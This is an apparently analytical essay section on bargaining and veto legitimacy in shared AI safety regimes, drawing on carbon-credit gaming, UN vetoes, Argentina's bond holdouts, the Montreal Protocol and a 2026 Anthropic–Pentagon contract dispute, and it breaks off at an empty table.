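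In 2022 a researcher writing as Diffractor proposed the **ROSE value**, short for random-order surplus extraction, to make threats less profitable. One side, chosen at random, moves first. It assumes the other side would otherwise do whatever is best for itself, and pays that side just enough to choose the action with the highest combined payoff instead. The first mover keeps the rest of that payoff. Each side's ROSE value is its average payoff over the two possible orders.

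Suppose the cap gives each side 50 if both join. If D moves first and joins, the labs could get 50 by doing what is best for themselves, so D has to leave them 50 and keeps the other 50. If D also inflicts the harm, the total falls from 100 to 79 and the labs' best result falls from 50 to 30, so D keeps only 49. The harm reduces the total by more than it reduces the amount D has to leave the labs. D therefore does not inflict the harm, and both sides get 50 whichever moves first.

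This protection covers harm that D would inflict whatever the labs did. Suppose instead that D can commit to harming them unless they hand over 20. The labs' best result is now 30 whether they pay or not, and the total is still 100 if they pay. D keeps 70 when it moves first and 50 when the labs do, for an average of 60. The threat is profitable again, but its value depends on how much D can extract, not on how severe the harm is. If the threatened harm rose to 200 and the labs could still hand over only 20, D's ROSE value would stay at 60, while its coco value would rise to 149.5.

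The ROSE value can also be hard on a participant that threatens nothing. Suppose D's consent is essential, joining costs it 4, and the whole benefit of 100 goes to the labs. Under the rule, D receives 4 and no share of the gain. If D spent the 4 on monitoring equipment before the talks, it receives nothing, because joining no longer costs it anything. A small provider should therefore have a contract before it prepares for a regime under this rule. Diffractor proved that the ROSE value is the only solution meeting a short list of conditions when one side can only pay, but had no equally satisfactory argument for the general case. The rule can also produce several solutions when the sides can't pay each other in money.

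D would have to accept either rule in advance, and a provider with a strong threat has good reason to prefer Nash's. The ROSE value seems more useful as a check on a proposed payment. If ignoring D's ability to do harm would sharply reduce its payment, the labs are probably paying for the threat.

### Russian factories that made more gas to destroy

Paying for restraint can go wrong even when nobody makes a threat. Under the Kyoto Protocol's Joint Implementation scheme, projects that reduced greenhouse gas emissions in industrial countries earned credits, each worth one tonne of carbon dioxide, which buyers could use to cover their own emissions. Some Russian chemical plants earned credits by destroying sulphur hexafluoride (SF₆) and HFC-23, a by-product of making a refrigerant. A tonne of HFC-23 counted as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide under Kyoto's accounting, so destroying one tonne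 would bring in €11,700 even at €1 a credit.

Lambert Schneider and Anja Kollmuss studied these plants in 2015. Waste gas generation rose dramatically between 2008, when crediting began, and 2013, they say in Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases*. In 2011 three projects removed safeguards from their project documents and then raised gas production to unprecedented levels, according to Carbon Pulse's *Three-quarters of JI offsets unlikely to have led to GHG cuts*. Output of the main products did not rise to match, so it cannot explain the increase. Physics Today's *Loophole exploited in carbon-credit facilities* (2015) adds that the credits could be worth more than the cost of destroying the gas, and sometimes more than the cost of making the main product.

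Schneider estimated that four plants had issued between 28 and 33 million excess credits since 2011. The plants destroyed the extra gas, so the damage came from buyers who used the credits to justify real emissions elsewhere. The Stockholm Environment Institute explains that a larger figure, 600 million tonnes, refers to doubtful credits across the whole scheme. Yeo (2015) reports in *Russian industry paid to increase emissions under UN carbon credits scheme* that weak oversight was an important part of the problem.

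Payments can also change what people regard as normal. Many Chinese plants had vented HFC-23 before they could earn credits for burning it. After the European Union decided in 2011 to stop accepting such credits, an official at the Chinese fund that handled the revenue said that plants would stop burning the gas if nobody bought them. The plants would then be returning to what was normal before the scheme, but compared with recent years they would be doing serious damage unless somebody paid. India resolved the same ambiguity in 2016 by ordering its producers to destroy the gas at their own expense.

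For AI labs or providers to behave like the Russian plants, several things would have to be true:

- The payment would have to exceed the cost of starting a dangerous project, or of preparing one convincingly.
- The payer would have to measure restraint against the recipient's recent work or stated plans, which the recipient could inflate.
- Outsiders would have to be unable to tell whether the project would have gone ahead without the payment.

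The cost condition depends heavily on the cap. A run of 10²⁴ operations costs about $1.4 million in rented compute, so a regime that paid $2 million for each abandoned run would give many small companies a reason to plan one. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations costs about $700 million, and few companies could start one just to be paid to stop. But even under the higher cap, a lab could exaggerate its plans at little cost, much as a plant could raise its gas output, unless evaluators inside the company could check whether it had reserved chips and assigned staff before anyone mentioned compensation.

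## When a small actor's veto is legitimate

D may have threatened nobody and still have no right to decide whether the labs get their cap. To judge its veto, one has to answer three separate questions:

1. May the actor refuse to be bound?
2. May it stop others from binding themselves?
3. If it has that power, is it using it properly?

India's position on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996 shows how the answers can differ. India was entitled to refuse to sign, because under general international law a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to it. Its decision to withhold agreement at the Conference on Disarmament is harder to justify, because it would have kept the other states from adopting a text for themselves. The treaty's entry-into-force clause also made India's refusal to sign an obstacle for everyone else, but the governments that wrote the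 clause had chosen to make their own commitments depend on India's, and India had protested at being on the list of states whose ratification was required.

Companies have less freedom to refuse than states do. D may decline a cap that the labs agree on privately, but it must obey the same cap if its country enacts it.

### The case for requiring consent

The usual argument for a veto has three premises. A shared regime places burdens on its members. It is unjust to burden somebody for the sake of something that doesn't benefit them. And each member knows better than the others whether its own benefits outweigh its burdens. If all three are true, unanimous acceptance is the only reliable test of whether a regime is fair to everyone.

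The Swedish economist Knut Wicksell made this argument about taxes in 1896. He wanted a parliament to vote on each public expenditure together with the taxes that would pay for it. According to *The Wicksellian Unanimity Rule* (2009), he thought requiring unanimity would guarantee that everybody benefits in line with what they paid. The rule need not stop worthwhile projects, because members can rearrange the costs until everybody gains. The labs could do this by paying D to join.

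Wicksell later settled for majorities of three-quarters or seven-eighths because full unanimity would often be too hard to reach. A more serious problem is that his argument assumes the initial distribution of income is just. The equivalent assumption for AI is that a lab is entitled to its present freedom to train whatever it likes. If its training seriously endangers people who never agreed to the risk, a cap may take away only a freedom that the lab should not have had.

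The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock developed the argument in their 1962 book *The Calculus of Consent*. One chapter, *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, asks which voting rule a person would choose before knowing which decisions will come up. It compares external costs, which are what the person expects to lose from decisions that others make against their interests, with decision costs, which are the time and effort spent reaching agreement. When a voting rule requires more people to agree, external costs fall and decision costs rise.

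Suppose ten parties are choosing how many of them must agree to a restriction. If exactly the required number agree, and each party is equally likely to be among those that don't, requiring eight to agree gives each party a 20 per cent chance of being overruled. The bargaining costs below are invented, but they rise steeply near unanimity, as Buchanan and Tullock expected.

| Consents required | Bargaining cost to each party | Total expected cost if being overruled costs 20 | Total expected cost if being overruled costs 300 |
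|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 10 | 122 |
| 8 | 4 | 8 | 64 |
| 9 | 8 | 10 | 38 |
| 10 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

A party that would lose 20 by being overruled does best with a rule requiring eight parties to agree, while one that would lose 300 prefers unanimity. Buchanan and Tullock drew the same conclusion about decisions that could severely harm an individual, such as changes to property rights. On these grounds, a veto over inspections that might expose a lab's most valuable secrets is much easier to defend than a veto over the format of an annual report.

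Bargaining becomes so difficult near unanimity because the others cannot replace a party that holds out. *The Costs of Decision-Making*, another chapter of the book, gives the example of towns where any 20 per cent of the property owners in an area can block an exception to local zoning rules. If the area has 20 owners, it takes four to block an exception, so no single owner can hold out for a payment.

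Vetoes can also protect minorities. The three labs might agree on monitoring with fixed costs that they can easily afford but a small competitor can't, and a veto would force them to take the competitor into account. But Steven Levitsky and Daniel Ziblatt's *When Should the Majority Rule?* contrasts the American Bill of Rights, which protects individual rights, with the Senate's filibuster, which protects the interests of legislative minorities but arguably not their rights. Southern senators used the filibuster for decades to obstruct civil rights laws. A small lab therefore has a better claim to veto a decision that would seize its property than one that would reduce its market share.

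A third defence of vetoes is that they stop the strong from writing agreements to suit themselves. Allen Buchanan (the philosopher, not the economist) and Robert Keohane reject this defence in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006). They object that requiring every state's consent would give "a legitimacy veto to tyrannies". They also argue that weak states, which are a majority in most international institutions, generally have more to fear from powerful states acting outside those institutions than inside them.

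That reply is persuasive for a treaty between the United States and China. If a small state blocked it, both could still build what they liked, and the small state would be no safer. It is less persuasive for export controls that depend on Dutch machines, because the strong state cannot act without the weak one's help. Buchanan and Keohane also point out that a weak state's consent may be barely voluntary. Countries join the World Trade Organization partly because staying out is so costly, and a small country whose access to chips depended on signing an AI treaty would be in much the same position.

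### What unanimity does to people who want change

*The Rule of Unanimity*, another chapter by Buchanan and Tullock, claims that a rational person would always support unanimity if reaching agreement took almost no time or effort. The political scientist Douglas Rae (1975) disagreed, arguing that a universal right of consent is logically impossible because people who disagree still have to live under one arrangement or another. If some parties want a cap and others don't, some will reject the outcome either way. A unanimity rule imposes the existing arrangement on everyone who wants to change it.

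Rae compared voting rules mathematically in 1969. In a small example in the same spirit, five parties each independently favour or oppose a cap with equal probability. A party can be disappointed either by having to obey a cap it opposed or by going without a cap it wanted.

| Consents required | Chance of having to obey an unwanted cap | Chance of going without a wanted cap |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 16% | 16% |
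| 4 of 5 | 3% | 34% |
| 5 of 5 | 0% | 47% |

If an unwanted cap and a missing one are equally bad, a simple majority is best, with a 31 per cent combined chance of the two, against 47 per cent under unanimity. Requiring four of the five is best if an unwanted cap is between one and a half and four times as bad as a missing one, and unanimity is best only if it is more than four times as bad. Buchanan and Tullock's conclusion therefore depends on judging interference to be much worse than inaction. That may be right for a tax, but a party might well think the opposite about a cap meant to prevent a catastrophe.

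Requiring more votes can also hurt the minority it is supposed to protect. McGann (2004), in *The Tyranny of the Supermajority*, argues that simple majority rule protects the worst-off minority most, because it gives them the best chance of overturning a bad outcome. In one of his examples, eight voters are split into groups of 3, 3 and 2. If a proposal needs five votes, any two groups can pass it, so the smallest has as much bargaining power as the others. If it needs six, the two larger groups can pass it without the smallest, which can no longer form a winning alliance with just one of them. If it needs seven, every group has a veto, but the smallest can overturn a bad arrangement only if both of the others agree.

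McGann's argument works best when alliances shift and mistakes are reversible. It offers little to a lab that the same rivals always outvote, or to one whose secrets have already leaked. But releasing a dangerous model is also irreversible, so the possibility of permanent harm does not by itself favour a veto. It matters more whether the permanent harm would come from the rule or from its absence.

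A veto may also fail to preserve the status quo. If a party blocks every revision of a compute cap, the cap stays the same on paper but allows more capable models as algorithms improve.

A veto also conflicts with political equality, since one participant's refusal outweighs the agreement of all the others. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that, for a choice between two options, majority rule is the only rule that treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and responds positively to votes. This argument is strong for citizens but weaker for companies, because three labs that outvote D are a majority of the participants but don't represent a majority of any population. The people most endangered by a model may have no vote under either majority rule or a veto.

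### Conditions for a legitimate veto

Buchanan and Keohane wrote about institutions such as the World Trade Organization and the Security Council. They define legitimacy as a right to rule, which an institution can have without being fully just. In their view, a legitimate institution should have the continuing consent of democratic states, though not of every one. It should not persist in violating the least controversial human rights, and it should provide benefits that people could not otherwise get and do roughly what it claims to do. Outsiders should also be able to examine its conduct and challenge its goals.

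These standards were not designed for single participants, but a veto holder also decides what other people may do, so it seems fair to hold it to similar standards. Some of the six conditions below are more controversial than others.

1. The decision seriously affects the actor. Few people would deny that somebody with a stake deserves a hearing. Whether a stake justifies a veto is disputed, since a frontier cap may affect billions of people and they cannot all have one.
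2. The actor's power has a fair source, such as an agreed rule or honestly acquired property. D would fail this condition if it had bought and closed its rival E to become indispensable. The hard case is luck, for instance if D simply happens to own the only suitable facility when negotiations begin.
3. The actor gives public reasons that concern the decision itself. Buchanan and Keohane ask institutions to justify their most controversial policies in public, though they accept that open bargaining can encourage posturing. The demand for relevance is more controversial, because trading unrelated favours is a normal part of politics. It can even protect minorities, who give way on matters of little importance to them in return for support on vital ones.
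4. The actor behaves in good faith. Hardly anyone disputes this in principle, but motives are hard to observe. A practical test is whether the actor drops its objection when the others offer a remedy for it.
5. Somebody can hold the actor to account, which requires known standards, information about its conduct and a way to make misconduct costly. The dispute is over who that should be. Buchanan and Keohane note that the World Bank has traditionally been highly accountable, but to its largest donors. A lab that answers only to its shareholders has a similar defect.
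6. The refusal does not do grave harm to people outside the negotiation. This corresponds to the requirement to respect basic human rights, which include physical security. People will disagree about how likely the harm must be, and about when a refusal to help amounts to causing it.

Buchanan and Keohane warn against "duty dumping", which is assuming that an institution has a duty merely because it has the means and nobody else is acting. This warning is relevant to the last condition. If D is the only provider that can check training records, that alone does not oblige it to do so.

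Buchanan and Keohane treat their three criteria of rights, benefits and integrity as matters of degree, so an institution's claim is stronger the more of them it meets. The first five conditions for a veto can work the same way, though grave harm should count for more. Buchanan and Keohane likewise say that an institution that abuses human rights cannot make up for it by liberalising trade.

Others think that no single test of legitimacy will fit both treaties and company schemes. *Legitimacy in intergovernmental and non-state global governance* (Bernstein, 2011) argues that what counts as legitimate depends on the communities that must accept an institution's authority and on the wider norms around them. On this view, engineers and customers might accept a veto in a standard written by labs, even if citizens would reject the same veto in a treaty.

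### Four invented refusals

The table gives a tentative verdict on four cases. Each assumes that the actor's consent really is indispensable to the regime.

| Case | May it refuse to be bound? | May it stop the others? | Is it using the power properly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lab fears that inspectors will pass its secrets to rivals | Yes, until the inspections are secure | For a limited time | Yes, if adequate safeguards would satisfy it |
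| A provider demands an unrelated subsidy | Yes, if it owes nobody restraint | Doubtful | No, if people outside the talks pay |
| A host state bears a local risk but has no seat | Yes, it may refuse the site | Not the cap as a whole | Yes, if its demands concern the risk |
| A lab's sincere refusal leaves everyone exposed to catastrophe | No | No | Sincerity is not enough |

The lab that fears for its secrets meets most of the conditions. Theft of its model or methods would do it severe and permanent damage, it can explain the danger without revealing the secrets, and its fear is reasonable if the inspectors also work for competitors. The other parties could offer inspectors who are barred from working for a rival for several years, or restrict them to examining records on the lab's premises. If the lab accepts, its refusal has improved the regime. If it rejects every such arrangement and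 proposes none of its own, secrecy probably isn't its real reason. Either way, its objection applies only to the inspection and doesn't justify opposing the cap.

The provider that wants a subsidy, perhaps for a new office building, has no complaint about the cap. Asking for the subsidy is not extortion if the provider owes nobody restraint and has threatened nothing. The labs might be glad to pay, since a building could cost them less than a share of the gains. The case against the provider is stronger if the money came from a government, because taxpayers would be buying the consent of a company whose costs the regime had not increased. A subsidy would be much easier to defend if the regime required new record-keeping and the money covered it.

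A coalition might want to store thousands of monitored chips in a small country that has no vote in the council running the regime. The site could become a target for sabotage or a missile. Buchanan and Tullock's reasoning favours requiring the host country's consent, because the damage could be severe and would fall mainly on its own population. The country may refuse the site, or ask for air defences, money and a say in how the facility operates. But if the coalition could use another site, the refusal would not block the cap. Even if no other site existed, the country's stake would be in the facility, which would give it a weak claim to dictate how much compute labs elsewhere may use.

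The most difficult case is a lab that objects sincerely. Suppose it believes the cap would let a less careful competitor take the lead, and it wants to continue a project that others think has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing everyone. With about 8 billion people alive, that is an expected loss of 800,000 lives. The lab's own estimate is 1 in a million, which still implies 8,000 deaths. On either estimate, the lab would be imposing a large risk on people who have not accepted it, and its right to make its own decisions does not cover that.

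This arithmetic is limited because nobody can measure such small probabilities, and the lab could reply that a delay would hold back medicines that might save more than 8,000 people. It might also be right about its competitor. These reasons are relevant, and the other participants should answer them. But the lab profits if its estimate prevails, so it is a poor sole judge, and the others would be justified in overruling it if they had a lawful way to do so.

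### The Security Council veto as a problem of justification

The five permanent members of the UN Security Council are large actors, but few vetoes have provoked as much argument as theirs about what veto holders owe everyone else. The UN Charter does not require a permanent member to give a reason for its veto.

The standard defence of the permanent members' veto on the UN Security Council is that the great powers would not have joined the United Nations in 1945 without it, and that it keeps the Council from ordering military action against a nuclear power. This explains well why the other members accept the veto. It is a weaker argument that the permanent members have a right to it, because it depends on how much damage they could do by leaving or fighting. Levitsky and Ziblatt similarly argue that special protections for powerful minorities may have helped to secure transitions to democracy,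 but that today's healthiest democracies empower majorities.

Buchanan and Keohane think the UN Security Council's legitimacy is damaged if its way of making decisions leaves it unable to stop large-scale violations of basic human rights, since it now acknowledges stopping them as one of its chief goals. Russia's veto on 25 February 2022 of a draft resolution condemning its own invasion of Ukraine is an obvious example. The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from votes on peaceful settlement, but not from votes on enforcement.

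That veto also shows a flaw in treating a stake in a decision as grounds for a veto. Russia had an enormous stake in the vote, which was a good reason not to let it decide. A stake supports a veto over burdens that others want to place on the actor, but it counts against a veto over a judgement of the actor's own conduct. A lab should therefore not be able to veto a finding that its own model is dangerous, however much the finding would harm the lab.

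Two months after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the UN General Assembly tried to put more pressure on permanent members of the Security Council to justify their vetoes. Its *Standing mandate for a General Assembly debate when a veto is cast* (2022), or resolution 76/262, requires the Assembly to meet within 10 working days of any veto and debate the situation. It also invites the Council to send the Assembly a special report on the veto at least 72 hours before the debate. Liechtenstein tabled the text, and its 83 co-sponsors included the permanent members France, Britain and the United States, the United Nations reported. China and Russia did not co-sponsor it, but the Assembly adopted it without a vote. Arrocha Olabuenaga, in *Introductory Note to G.A. Res. 76/262*, calls the resolution a great step forward for accountability. The first debate took place on 8 June 2022, after China and Russia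 had vetoed a Security Council resolution on North Korea.

Resolution 76/262 partly meets the conditions on public reasons and accountability. Permanent members now face a public debate about each veto, but they still don't have to give good reasons, and the General Assembly can't reverse the result. UN News' *General Assembly debates Security Council’s rising veto use* (2024) explains that Assembly resolutions carry moral and political weight but are not binding. It also reports that, at the April 2024 debate, Russia's deputy representative called the veto the cornerstone of the UN and dismissed the resolution as self-promotion.

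According to the article's title, veto use was rising two years after the Assembly adopted the resolution. The wars in Ukraine and Gaza account for much of the increase, so nobody can tell how many vetoes there would have been without the debates. A duty to explain is unlikely to stop an actor that has already decided to accept criticism, but it should have more effect on a small company that depends on its customers' goodwill.

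### States left outside a coalition of democracies

A shared safety regime may leave some people with no influence, which is the opposite problem from a veto that gives one participant too much. Ryan (2026) raises this objection in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, a response to Amodei's June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Amodei proposed that democracies coordinate their AI rules, share advanced chips among trusted partners and restrict their adversaries' access, with universal participation as a longer-term hope.

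Ryan replies that an engineered disease or an uncontrolled AI system would not stop at the coalition's borders. Many developing countries are especially exposed because their hospitals have little spare capacity, their infrastructure is poorly defended against hackers, and their economies rely on a few digital platforms. Amodei's essay mentions them only once, as possible recipients of benefits. Ryan argues that people who must follow rules should have some part in shaping them, and that a coalition that claims authority from democracy weakens that claim by shutting others out.

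Much the same objection applies to Amodei's September plan, because it leaves coordination with authoritarian governments until last. When a state joins at the end, others will already have written most of the rules.

How serious this is depends on whom the rules restrict. If American labs agree to audit their own models, as they did in the White House Accord, a government in Africa may wish the audits were stricter, but it has lost nothing. If a coalition limits which countries can buy chips, it leaves states that never consented worse off, and Wicksell's argument then supports the outsiders. Buchanan and Keohane add that democratic governments answer to their own citizens and tend to neglect foreigners, so even rules that all the world's democracies agreed on could harm the world's poorest people.

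Ryan asks only for seats, however, which carry much less power than vetoes. He wants a UN process on verifying frontier AI, with the most exposed states at the centre of setting standards for testing and reporting. He would also give a body broader than any one coalition the power to certify dangerous systems and, where necessary, restrict them. If such a process required unanimity among the UN's 193 members, it would almost certainly fail.

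Ryan himself describes how one powerful state can wreck an inclusive negotiation. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft protocol for verifying the Biological Weapons Convention and abandoned a decade of work. He takes this as a reason to invest in better verification and to begin early, but it is also a reason to doubt that a broad forum alone would protect weak states.

A coalition that starts small can partly answer the exclusion objection if outsiders can see how it works, challenge its rules and join on terms that are still open to change. Buchanan and Keohane insist that people outside an institution be able to contest whose interests it serves, but they don't demand a worldwide democracy first, because the conditions for one don't exist. Outside challenges would be hardest to arrange for chip controls aimed at a rival, because the coalition least wants to hear that rival's objections.

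### Anthropic's refusal of two military uses

The dispute between Anthropic and the US defence department in February 2026 concerned a government contract, not a shared safety regime, but it raised the same questions about what a supplier may refuse. Anthropic's Claude was then the only AI model in use for the military's most sensitive work, according to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026). The company was willing to adapt its usage policies for the Pentagon, but it would not allow mass surveillance of Americans or the development of weapons that fire without human involvement.

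The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told Amodei that he would not let any company dictate the terms on which the Pentagon makes operational decisions, or object to individual uses. Semafor had earlier reported the military's view that the buyer makes the final decision about how to use AI, as with any other technology or weapon. Hegseth gave Anthropic until Friday 27 February to agree or lose a contract worth $200 million according to *Hegseth issues an ultimatum to ‘woke AI’ startup Anthropic* (Angelo, 2026).

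Anthropic had a good claim to refuse to be bound. A supplier can ordinarily decline to sell a product for a particular purpose, and a customer that dislikes the terms can go elsewhere. The claim would have been weaker if Congress had ordered the company to provide the service, but the demand came from a department during a contract dispute.

Withholding its own model from the two uses would not let Anthropic stop the military from pursuing them with another company's model. Its position in the most sensitive work gave it some practical blocking power, at least until the Pentagon could install a replacement. But Owen Daniels of Georgetown University said Meta, Google and xAI had been willing to accept the department's policy of allowing all lawful uses, and PBS quoted him as concluding that Anthropic's bargaining power was "limited".

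The Pentagon had a more reasonable worry about objections to individual uses. A commander can plan around a limit written into a contract, but a supplier that could object once an operation had begun would be deciding military questions without a democratic mandate, and perhaps without knowing the circumstances. Hegseth raised a claim that Anthropic had taken concerns to its partner Palantir, which suggests he feared this kind of interference. The two exceptions Anthropic defended in public, however, were general and known in advance.

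The refusal does fairly well on the six conditions. Anthropic's reasons were public and concerned the uses themselves, and it kept to them at the risk of losing revenue, which is some evidence of good faith. Its stake was less direct, since the people surveillance or autonomous weapons might harm are mostly outsiders. The refusal is weakest on accountability, because voters can't remove a company's executives as they can a government. The Pentagon could also argue that the refusal would harm soldiers by denying them a better tool. That argument is weaker when other suppliers are willing, and any harm to soldiers would have to be weighed against the harm to people the two limits protect.

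The government's response went well beyond finding another supplier. The progressive outlet Common Dreams reported that Hegseth threatened either to declare Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which would blacklist it for military work, or to use the Defense Production Act to force it to adapt its product. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude is too risky to buy and the second that the government can't do without it. On the Friday, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology.

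Anthropic answered that no punishment would change its position on the two uses. It called the designation legally unsound and said it would challenge any such designation in court. It also said Hegseth had no statutory authority to enforce his suggestion that anyone doing business with the military would have to stop doing business with Anthropic. Ending the contract would have returned both sides to where they stood before it, but driving away Anthropic's other customers would have left the company worse off than if it had never sold to the military. A small supplier facing that prospect might give up even a well-founded refusal.

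## Rules that limit holdout and still protect objectors

Several rules can reduce what a holdout gains from a shared safety regime, but they can also weaken actors with good reasons to refuse. In the payment example, D gets 51 because it has a veto, although joining costs it only 4. Governments and companies have dealt with similar problems outside AI, and their experience shows how much each remedy would reduce that payment and whom it might harm.

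### Rhode Island and the nine-state rule

In February 1781 the American Congress asked the 13 states to let it collect a 5 per cent duty on imports, mainly to pay the debts of the War of Independence. Under the Articles of Confederation, the country's first constitution, every state legislature had to approve such a change. Rhode Island, which had less than 2 per cent of the population, rejected the duty in November 1782 by 53 votes to none. Virginia then withdrew its approval, and the plan collapsed.

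Rhode Island had serious objections to the duty. Its economy depended on trade, so it expected to pay more than its share. The duty also had no fixed end date, and its collectors would not answer to the state. Congress's next proposal, in 1783, limited the duty to 25 years and let the states appoint the collectors. Rhode Island eventually accepted this version, but New York attached conditions that Congress rejected. The unanimity rule had improved the proposal but left Congress without the money.

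The Constitution of 1787 avoided this problem by taking effect once nine states had ratified it, and only among the states that did. Its framers ignored the unanimity requirement in the Articles of Confederation. In June 1788, New Hampshire became the ninth state to ratify, and the new government began work the following year without Rhode Island.

Rhode Island could still refuse to be bound, but it could no longer stop the other states. It might have kept some practical blocking power, because importers could have avoided the new federal duties by landing foreign goods there and carrying them overland. Congress therefore taxed foreign goods that came in through Rhode Island. In May 1790 the Senate passed a bill, 13 to 8, to cut off trade with the state. Rhode Island ratified the Constitution on 29 May, 34 to 32.

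A lower threshold would affect D in the same way. If a cap needs the consent of actors holding 60 per cent of the compute, D's vote is worth nothing. But if D's chips could still be used to break the cap, the labs still need D and the payment stays at 51. A threshold is easy to write, but the actors that would lose a veto have to accept it first, or the others have to start again without them, as the nine states did. A threshold is easiest to defend when it binds only those who join.

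A rule can give objectors more protection by letting a small group of them, called a **blocking minority**, stop a decision. In the Council of the European Union, most laws need the support of 55 per cent of the member states, representing 65 per cent of the population. At least four states must oppose a law to block it, so Germany, France and Italy cannot block one alone, although they have nearly half the population. If a cap needed the support of three of the four participants, D could block it only by persuading one lab to refuse too. A lab is more likely to support an objection about insecure inspections than a demand for money that would go only to D, though D could offer the lab a share.

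### Argentina's bondholders and majority clauses

Lenders to a bankrupt government also face a holdout problem. If most accept less than they are owed, the government can afford to pay the rest in full, so each lender would prefer to hold out.

Argentina defaulted on about $82 billion of bonds in 2001. In exchanges in 2005 and 2010, holders of about 93 per cent of the debt accepted new bonds worth roughly a third of the original value. Several investment funds refused and sued in New York, whose law governed many of the bonds. In 2012 a judge ordered Argentina not to pay the holders of the new bonds unless it also paid these funds in full. The order gave a small minority a practical veto over payments to everyone else. After the US Supreme Court declined to hear Argentina's appeal in 2014, the country defaulted again.

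Argentina had tried to make concessions expensive for itself by promising the holders of its 2005 bonds any better terms that it voluntarily offered to holdouts before the end of 2014. The government cited this clause as a reason not to settle, but the holdout funds waited. In 2016 a new government agreed to pay the four largest funds $4.65 billion, or 75 per cent of what they claimed. One of them, NML Capital, received about $2.3 billion on bonds with a face value of $617 million.

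Many bonds already had majority clauses, which let holders of 75 per cent of an issue bind the rest. But a fund could buy a blocking share of one small issue. In a $1 billion issue it needed just over $250 million of bonds, which might cost $75 million after a default. In August 2014 the International Capital Market Association, a trade body, published a stronger model clause that lets the government pool the votes on all its bonds. If the pool is $60 billion, a fund needs more than $15 billion of bonds to block a deal.

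The model clause protects the minority by requiring the government to make the same offer to every holder in a pooled vote and by excluding bonds the government controls from the vote. These protections do not prevent every abuse. When Argentina restructured about $65 billion of debt in 2020, it wanted to choose after the vote which bonds to pool, so that it could leave out those with the most objectors. Creditors protested, and Argentina accepted limits on the practice. Holders of about 93.5 per cent of the bonds agreed to the deal, and the majority clauses extended it to 99 per cent.

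A creditor bound by such a vote loses money it was promised. This is easier to justify when the clause was in the contract from the start, because the buyer could take it into account in the price. An AI regime would also do better to settle its voting rule before anyone knows who will be the holdout. If a majority changed the rule during a dispute with D, it would be hard to tell whether it was simply taking D's rights.

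### Paying D what joining costs

A regime could reimburse participants for the costs that they can prove and pay nothing more. D would then receive 4 instead of 51.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is the best-known precedent. China and India stayed out at first and asked for help with the cost of substitutes. In 1990 the parties set up a fund to cover developing countries' "agreed incremental costs", meaning the extra cost of complying. They gave it $160 million for its first three years, to rise to $240 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. A committee with equal numbers of developed and developing countries approves the payments, and neither group can outvote the other.

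The word "agreed" shows that some bargaining remained. In 1999, for example, the committee settled on $150 million to end China's production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main chemicals involved. But the two sides were arguing about the cost of closing factories, not the value of an intact ozone layer.

A formula cannot remove D's veto, so D could reject 4 and ask for more. The labs would have to commit to paying D no more than 4, perhaps by promising every other provider whatever they pay D. With ten such providers, paying D an extra 1 would cost the labs 10. This method is risky because a holdout that can wait may not believe the promise will last, as Argentina's experience shows.

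A regime could limit holdout by asking every provider to promise reasonable terms before it decides whose facilities to use. Organisations that set technical standards often ask patent owners for a similar promise on licence fees before a standard makes their patents indispensable. Motorola had made such promises for patents used in video and Wi-Fi standards. It later asked Microsoft for 2.25 per cent of the price of products using them, a fee Microsoft put at more than $4 billion a year. In 2013 a federal judge in Seattle set the fee at about $1.8 million a year.

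Reimbursement also requires auditors, and it encourages providers to pad their costs, as carbon credits encouraged Russian chemical plants to do. It may underpay an honest provider whose losses are hard to document, such as revenue lost when customers leave because they dislike inspections. Adding a modest fixed margin to proven costs would reduce this unfairness without giving D half the gain.

### Keeping a second provider ready

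IBM did not want to depend on one maker of processors for its first personal computer, so Intel agreed in 1982 to let its competitor AMD make the same family of chips. Once the design had become an industry standard, Intel refused to share its next major processor, the 386, which came out in 1985. AMD did not sell its own version until 1991. Buyers were protected only while Intel's licence to AMD covered the chips they wanted.

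A spare provider gives the labs an alternative to D. If using it costs 10, D's payment falls from 51 to 10, so the labs would be willing to spend up to 41 beforehand to have the spare. But most of this spending would be wasteful for the four participants as a group, because paying D only moves money between them, while an idle data centre uses up real resources. A spare makes more sense if it also protects against fires and equipment failures, or if D's refusal might delay the cap.

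D has little ground for complaint, because nobody has a right to be the only supplier. The main drawback is that building and certifying a facility that can check training records could take years, so the regime would have to start building well before D refused.

### Trade limits and help under the Montreal Protocol

The parties to the Montreal Protocol also agreed to restrict trade with countries that stayed out. In 1990 they banned imports of the controlled chemicals from those countries, and they later banned exports of the chemicals to them and trade in products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. The restrictions made staying out less attractive and stopped factories from moving abroad and selling the same chemicals back.

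South Korea, which exported many products that used CFCs, joined in 1992, and researchers commonly cite the trade restrictions as a reason. By 2009 every UN member state had ratified the protocol. The fund, a ten-year delay for developing countries and falling prices for substitutes all helped, so nobody can say how much the restrictions achieved alone. Together, they made it harder for reluctant countries to stay out and easier for them to join.

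The original text also protected countries that were willing to follow the controls without joining the treaty. Such a country could keep trading if the parties found that it fully complied with the controls and had submitted data to prove it.

In the payment example, a penalty of 20 for staying out affects D the same way as losing 20 of business, so the payment to D falls from 51 to 41. If enforcing the penalty would cost the labs 6, the payment falls only to 44. The penalty would have to cost D 96 more than it costs the labs to bring the payment down to 3, the least D would accept. Moderate pressure alone therefore cannot bring the payment that low when D is indispensable.

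### Export controls on states that do not join

Most of the measures Scher and colleagues propose against the spread of dangerous AI target states outside their proposed agreement. The coalition would begin with export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment. States that joined could receive security benefits and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, while those that resisted might face economic sanctions and visa bans. If someone was found working towards superintelligence, members could go further and "disrupt, slow, or impede" the project.

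Export controls would also need a ban on other assistance, because a country that cannot buy chips might rent them abroad over the internet or obtain a trained model from a company inside the coalition.

| Measure | What the coalition would have to do | How it might fail |
|---|---|---|
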